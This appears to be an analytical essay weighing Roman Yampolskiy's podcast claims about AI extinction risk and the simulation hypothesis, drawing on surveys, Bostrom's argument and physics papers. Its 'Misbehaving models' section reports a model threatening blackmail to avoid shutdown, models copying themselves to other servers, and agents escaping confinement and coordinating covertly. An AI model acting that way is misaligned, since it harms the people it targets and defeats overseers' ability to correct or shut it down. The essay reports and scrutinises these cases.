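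Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature, but his data support that explanation only weakly. The correlation between knowing this term and disagreeing that people overstate the risks was 0.23, which accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

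*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports much higher estimates from a very different group, the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. The speaker was Soares, co-author of the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The poll used the first question in the table but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. People who knew little about the subject changed their answers most. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Even in an audience that chose to hear this argument, and had just heard it from one of its leading advocates, the typical estimate was well below Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent.

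The best recent comparison with his conditional figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey of AI experts in May and June 2026. It asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe by 2100, defined as one that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2 percent if AI progress is slow, and 10 percent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Killing everyone is less likely than killing at least a tenth of humanity, so the experts' estimates for extinction should be no higher than these, which are already far below 99.9 percent.

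Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, gave even lower estimates. According to the current version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), in March 2026 they put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes at 5 percent on average, with about 3 percentage points of that from AI.

These results refute what Yampolskiy said about other experts, but they are much weaker evidence against his own estimate. Forecasters have misjudged AI before, sometimes by underestimating its progress. Kestin and Soares note that AI became good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than ten years earlier than forecasters had predicted.

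Yampolskiy's third piece of support was a letter saying that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, which he thought 12,000 computer scientists had signed. The closest match is a one-sentence statement from May 2023 that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Several hundred researchers and industry leaders signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They put AI in the same class of priority as nuclear war but did not say that the two are equally dangerous. Yampolskiy may have confused the statement with the pause letter he had signed two months earlier, which drew many more signatures. Still, the statement's actual signatories are better evidence than the number he gave for his broader point that serious people in the field take extinction seriously.

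### Misbehaving models

Rogan said he became nervous when AI systems started to show a drive to survive. He described a test in which researchers told a model it would be shut down and fed it false information about a man's affair, and the model threatened to tell the man's wife. He also mentioned models that tried to copy themselves to other servers when they faced replacement. Yampolskiy called blackmail the correct move in game theory for a system with everything at stake, and added that models will cheat to protect their learned values.

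In these contrived tests, the researchers supplied both the threat and the means of resisting it. The results therefore show what a model can do under pressure, but provide little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use. They do fit Yampolskiy's prediction that an agent will protect itself in order to achieve its other goals.

A less artificial incident occurred a year later, in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

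This is good evidence for part of Yampolskiy's case. The agents got past their confinement, cooperated without permission and did something harmful for a trivial goal. But the victims could recover, and outsiders could reconstruct what had happened. The break-in shows that developers can lose control of today's agents for a while, but not that a more capable system would keep control or use it to kill people.

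Much depends on how people respond to such warnings. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage by 2050. Some of the forecasters expected such events to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. Yampolskiy thinks there will be no second chance with superintelligence. Both views could be right if the warnings come from weaker systems and governments act on them in time.

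### What Yampolskiy would do about it

Yampolskiy wants developers to build narrow tools and not general superintelligence. Applying that rule requires deciding where one ends and the other begins, and there is no agreed test even for AGI. Limits on computing power are easier to enforce because inspectors can count chips, but they would not stay effective by themselves. Yampolskiy told Rogan that algorithms are improving exponentially. If so, the same number of chips will support a more capable system every year.

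Yampolskiy does not expect any company to stop alone. He said that if one chief executive decided the work was too dangerous, investors would withdraw their money or find a replacement, so he wants an agreement among all the leading laboratories. He also supports almost any law that slows them down, including ones that would move their money "from compute to lawyers".

Governments have shown they can act quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 12 June 2026 the United States used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But that order restricted who could use the models after their release, and Yampolskiy wants to stop companies from building more powerful ones.

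The usual objection is that China would build superintelligence if America did not. Yampolskiy told Rogan twice that it makes no difference who builds something nobody can control. He called the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. But his own view of superintelligence implies that the race isn't a prisoner's dilemma. If building superintelligence kills everyone, the winner gains nothing, and neither side has a reason to race once both understand this. He said himself that they race because they believe they can control it.

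The reply is that his answer works only if control is practically hopeless. Suppose a careful developer has a 40 percent chance of losing control and a reckless one has an 80 percent chance. Then it matters a great deal who builds superintelligence first, and what that developer wants matters too. Racing is still a bad response, because a developer in a hurry has less time to be careful.

Who leads also matters before anyone reaches superintelligence. Yampolskiy accepts this for war. He said that the side with the better AI will win and that supporting one's own side makes sense in the short term. It probably matters for politics too. The same expert panel estimated a roughly 25 percent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will turn authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. An agreement is harder to reach because each step towards superintelligence brings an advantage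 and nobody knows which step will go too far. Even if China would slow down once it no longer felt threatened, as Yampolskiy hopes, each side would need a way to check on the other.

By September 2026 Yampolskiy was calling for a permanent ban instead of a pause. This follows from his thesis, because a pause gives researchers time to solve a problem, which doesn't help if the problem has no solution. Someone less sure of the thesis would want a ban that ends when researchers can show that control works, a possibility that Yampolskiy's proposed prize allows for. Either kind of ban can be justified by a risk far below 99.9 percent, just as a 10 percent chance of a crash would keep most people off an aircraft.

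## Why does Yampolskiy think we live in a simulation, and how good is the argument?

Yampolskiy argues that we live in a simulation by projecting today's technology forward, as he does with AI. Virtual worlds already look and sound convincing, though touch lags behind, and he expects them eventually to match the detail of real physics. Developers are also getting close to making intelligent agents, which some people think are already conscious. Once both are cheap, an ordinary person could run billions of simulated worlds full of such agents. Most minds would then live in simulations, so any particular mind, including Rogan's, probably does.

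Yampolskiy also gave a version of the argument about Rogan himself. In Speak's transcript, he says "I can commit right now to run billion simulations of this exact interview" and concludes that Rogan is probably in one of them. He says half the people who hear this think it is the dumbest argument in the world and the other half think it is brilliant.

### Bostrom's three alternatives

The general argument comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, who drew a more cautious conclusion from it. He argued that at least one of three things must be true:

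1. Almost no civilizations at our level survive to reach technological maturity.
2. Almost no mature civilizations run many ancestor-simulations, which are detailed simulations of people like their own forebears.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

The reasoning rests on a short formula:

simulated fraction = (P × I × N) / (P × I × N + 1)

P is the fraction of civilizations that reach maturity, I is the fraction of those that want to run ancestor-simulations, and N is the average number of simulations each interested civilization runs. Suppose one civilization in a hundred matures, one in a hundred of those is interested, and each interested one runs a billion simulations. Then P × I × N is 100,000, and about one person in 100,000 is unsimulated.

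Bostrom expected N to be enormous. He estimated that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations, and that a planet-mass computer could perform about 10⁴² per second. With N that large, the simulated fraction is near 1 unless P or I is close to zero.

Bostrom uses what he calls a bland indifference principle to get from this fraction to a belief about oneself. If some percentage of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no detectable effects, anyone who has not been tested should put their own chance of carrying it at that percentage. He applies the same reasoning to the chance of being simulated.

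In 2003 Bostrom suggested dividing one's belief roughly evenly among the three alternatives, so he did not conclude that we are probably simulated. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he still gives the simulation only a "substantial probability" and declines to name a number. Yampolskiy would be surprised if this were the real world, and to justify that view he has to rule out the first two alternatives.

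Yampolskiy addressed the second alternative when Rogan asked why a superintelligence would waste resources on simulating territorial apes. He replied that the computer might be no more impressive to its owners than a phone, and that they might be running it for entertainment, for science, to find out which Starbucks coffee sells best, or to learn how to do AI research safely. A few enthusiasts would be enough, since the second alternative requires nearly every mature civilization either to lack anyone with both the wish and the means to run such simulations, or to enforce a ban.

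The first alternative is more awkward for him, because he named "future us" as a simple candidate for the simulators, yet he thinks humanity is almost certain to die out if it builds superintelligence. This conflict matters less if there are many civilizations. With P at one in a thousand and the other numbers unchanged, simulated people would still outnumber the rest by 10,000 to one, and an AI that had killed its makers might also run simulations. But if ours is the only civilization, we have one uncertain future rather than an average over many, and people disagree about how to reason from simulations that may never exist.

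### A billion copies of one interview

Yampolskiy's variant illustrates the disagreement. Suppose somebody is certain to run the billion simulations, the simulated Rogans are conscious, and the interview feels the same to them as to the original. Each of the billion and one Rogans then has one chance in a billion and one of being the original.

Now suppose there is only a 1 percent chance that anybody runs the simulations. Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were picked at random from the observers who actually exist in some group. If the group is everyone having exactly this experience, Rogan learns nothing about whether the simulations exist by finding himself in the interview, because at least one Rogan would be there either way. The chance that they exist stays at 1 percent, so the chance that he is in one is just under 1 percent.

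Under the self-indication assumption, a possible world is more likely the more observers it contains in one's position. The world with simulations gets a weight of 0.01 × 1,000,000,001, or about ten million, and the world without them gets 0.99 × 1. Rogan then has about one chance in ten million of being the original rather than a simulation.

Bostrom defended self-sampling in his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias* and rejected self-indication. He objected that self-indication would let a philosopher conclude, without any experiment, that whichever theory of the universe predicts the most people is almost certainly correct. The physicist Ken Olum and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith have defended self-indication. One attraction is that it cancels the doomsday argument, in which being born early in human history counts as evidence that humanity will end soon.

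Self-sampling does not always give the low answer, because the result depends on which people are counted in the group. If the group includes the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived, a billion extra Rogans make being Rogan far less surprising, and the answer is again close to certainty. Bostrom's bland indifference principle cannot settle this, because it is a rule for guessing which observer you are once you know how many of each kind there are, and it does not cover how likely the simulations are.

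An argument that gets stronger when the speaker names a bigger number is suspicious. On self-indication, promising a trillion simulations instead of a billion makes the case a thousand times stronger, unless listeners find the bigger promise a thousand times less believable. Yampolskiy also had no way to keep his promise in 2025. A recording of the interview preserves two voices and faces but not the memories and thoughts that an identical experience would need. Even if the variant works, it applies only to the two men in the studio, because somebody listening at home is having a different experience, which Yampolskiy did not promise to simulate.

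Both versions also assume that a computer program can be conscious. A conscious person who gives this a 50 percent chance of being true should put the chance that they are simulated at no more than about 50 percent. That limit may not hold under the self-indication assumption, which treats one's own existence as evidence that there are many observers. Bostrom assumed that programs can be conscious, noting that this view is widely but not universally accepted. Yampolskiy told Rogan that nobody can test for consciousness, even in another person.

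The philosopher Brian Weatherson has argued against the indifference principle itself. One reason to doubt it is that a person who sees a real table may have better evidence than a simulated person who only seems to see one, even if neither can tell the difference. Bostrom answers such doubts by saying that he starts from ordinary beliefs about the world, including its technology, and asks what follows from them.

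### Rogan's first time

Rogan kept objecting that if people are going to invent perfect simulations, there must be a time before they do, and he asked why this should not be that time. He had raised the same point with Bostrom on the show in 2019, and Bostrom calls it "Joe's notorious 'fourth option'".

Yampolskiy granted that this was possible but thought it statistically much less likely. Rogan pointed out that people can trace the technology from MS-DOS to the present, which suggests that they are still working toward a simulation. Yampolskiy answered that a simulation of those thirty years would look exactly the same from the inside. He is right, so the history of computing is not evidence either way. He also told Rogan to consider fifteen billion years and a multiverse in which the process had already happened billions of times. That would make it very unlikely that this is the first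 time, but he gave no evidence for the multiverse and had said earlier that most such theories cannot be tested. Near the end he added that "before" and "after" may have no meaning outside our universe.

Bostrom's reply is better. Nobody can tell whether they came before the simulations or live in one. If simulated people eventually outnumber the rest and everyone guesses that they came before the simulations, almost everyone is wrong. Rogan mostly accepted that simulated people will outnumber the rest when he called the technology inevitable. His case would be stronger if he doubted that anyone will ever run large numbers of conscious simulations.

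Scientific American's *Do We Live in a Simulation?* describes how the astronomer David Kipping built that doubt into a calculation. He gave even odds to the hypothesis that no simulations exist. Nobody is simulated in that case, so the overall chance that we are simulated cannot exceed one half. His result depends on those starting odds, which he chose because he had no data. If he had started with a 1 percent chance that simulations exist, the result would be at most 1 percent.

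Yampolskiy also found it suspicious that we live in the decade when people are about to invent both intelligence and virtual worlds. He called these "godlike inventions" and suggested that simulators would find this the most interesting moment to study. But people are most likely to discuss whether they live in a simulation when such inventions are in sight, so the timing of his conversation with Rogan is no great coincidence.

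### Light speed, quantum physics and religion

Yampolskiy thinks several odd features of physics make sense in a simulation. He said the speed of light is the rate at which the computer updates. But a slow computer would not create a speed limit that its inhabitants could notice, because their clocks and thoughts would slow down with it. A simulation would have such a limit if it ran on a grid where effects spread by at most one cell per step.

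A simulation run on a grid might also leave traces. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) looked for them in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* and found that the most energetic cosmic rays set the tightest limit on the grid's spacing. On such a grid, these rays might favour certain directions. Bostrom doubts that advanced simulators would use so crude a method, so finding no grid would be only weak evidence against a simulation.

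Yampolskiy thinks entanglement, in which measurements on distant particles give linked results, makes sense if everything passes through one processor. But a central processor could just as easily let people send messages faster than light, which entanglement does not allow. He also compared quantum measurement to a video game that draws only what the player is looking at. But in physics, a detector counts as an observer whether or not anybody looks at it. An ordinary computer also has to do more work to track an unmeasured quantum system, because the number of possibilities can double with every added particle.

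Finally, he compared the simulation hypothesis with religion, saying that the world's religions, apart from their local customs, agree that a superintelligence created a fake world as a test. He imagined telling an isolated tribe about his paper on simulation and returning three generations later to find that it had become a religion. Rogan objected that believers do not think the world is fake, and Yampolskiy replaced "fake" with "made". Even with that change, the claim does not fit Buddhism, which has no creator god. Bostrom sees no direct logical connection between the simulation hypothesis and an all-powerful God, because simulators would be natural beings subject to the laws of their own world.

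Yampolskiy admitted that he cannot prove by experiment that we live in a simulation. He said that nobody can tell from the inside what kind of simulation they are in unless the simulators tell them, "and they can lie to you". If so, we cannot learn much from the speed of light or the results of quantum experiments either.

### The physics papers of 2025

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, the astrophysicist Franco Vazza (2025) tried to rule out the simulation by calculating how much energy it would need. Physics limits how much information a region can hold, and erasing a bit of information always takes some energy. Vazza found that simulating the visible universe in full detail would take more energy than the universe contains. Simulating only the Earth in full detail would take about as much energy as pulling the Milky Way apart, and every step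 of the simulation would take roughly that much again.

Vazza then considered a less detailed simulation of Earth. Simulators would still have to model the planet's interior in detail, because a detector at the South Pole picks up high-energy neutrinos that have passed through it. Setting up this simulation would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes, but running it fast enough would require unattainable computing power. He concluded that no universe with our physics could simulate ours.

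Bostrom replies that simulators only have to convince the people inside the simulation. They could fill in details when somebody looks and fake the readings of a neutrino detector. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, a post announcing a published response to Vazza, likewise accepts that a universe like ours could not simulate a similar one, but says this misses Bostrom's premise.

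Yampolskiy could also answer that the outside world may have different physics, as Vazza allows. That would weaken his argument, because he extrapolates from our technology and our descendants, which are a poor guide to a world with other laws. Bostrom's three-way conclusion still holds, because if we are in a simulation, the third alternative is true, and if we are not, what we know about computers is a fair guide to what mature civilizations can do.

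In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025), Faizal, Krauss and colleagues instead use logic to argue against the simulation hypothesis. Gödel showed that any consistent, finite set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues infer that a complete account of physics needs truths that no algorithm can reach, and that a simulation, being an algorithm, would leave those truths out.

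But a computer can follow rules without being able to prove everything about their results. A home computer can run Conway's Game of Life, a simple grid world, although no general procedure can predict the fate of every pattern in it. A forum post, *Computation without a simulator*, argues similarly that people should expect to find unprovable truths in a universe that is itself a computation. Faizal and colleagues can exclude a simulation only if nature does something that no computer can reproduce, which they mostly assume rather than show.

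Wolpert (2025), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, starts from the opposite assumption, that computers can reproduce any physical process. He combines it with Stephen Kleene's theorem that a program can work with a complete copy of its own code, and proves that we could be in a simulation that we ourselves are running. There would then be two identical versions of us. The proof shows only that this is mathematically possible, so it doesn't support Yampolskiy's estimate of how likely we are to be in a simulation.

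### Personal universes

Yampolskiy also sees simulation as a partial remedy for the problem of value alignment, which is how to make an AI pursue what people want, even when they want different things. *Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) divides the problem into learning each person's values, combining them, and building a system that acts on the result. Yampolskiy thinks combining them may be impossible without sacrificing somebody's interests, so he proposes giving each person a virtual universe that adjusts to that person alone. Someone could be a king or a slave, visit other people's universes, or share one and leave through a "divorce" option. He told Lex Fridman that two religions fighting over one holy site could each have their own.

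Some conflicts would remain. A person may want to stop others from living as they like, and the paper concedes that such people might try to sabotage other universes or the real world. The paper also suggests filling a universe with characters who act like people but feel nothing, whereas the simulation argument depends on simulated people being conscious. Without a test for consciousness, nobody could be sure that the victims of a user playing a tyrant felt nothing.

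The proposal also doesn't solve the control problem. Yampolskiy told Rogan that "all we have to do is figure out how to control the substrate", meaning the superintelligence that runs all the universes. The paper assumes that this system is well aligned and leaves its security to future work. One advantage is that if the AI running one universe fails, the damage stays inside that universe. But every universe depends on the same underlying system, so if that system fails, nobody can escape to another universe.

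### The simulation and the case about AI

Yampolskiy's reasons for thinking that people cannot control a superintelligence don't depend on whether we live in a simulation, so a listener can accept either claim and reject the other. When Rogan asked what value life would have in a simulation, Yampolskiy answered that pain, friendship and love are still real to whoever feels them. An AI that killed or tortured simulated people would therefore do them just as much harm. Bostrom also thinks people in a simulation should behave much as they would otherwise, and recommends that they brush their teeth and be kind.

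Yampolskiy suggested that researchers could connect the two subjects by asking a confined superintelligence to break out of our world. If it succeeded, people would learn what is outside, and if it failed, they would know that a superintelligence can be contained. But one AI's failure would not show that a more capable one would fail too, and an AI that found a way out might not tell anyone.
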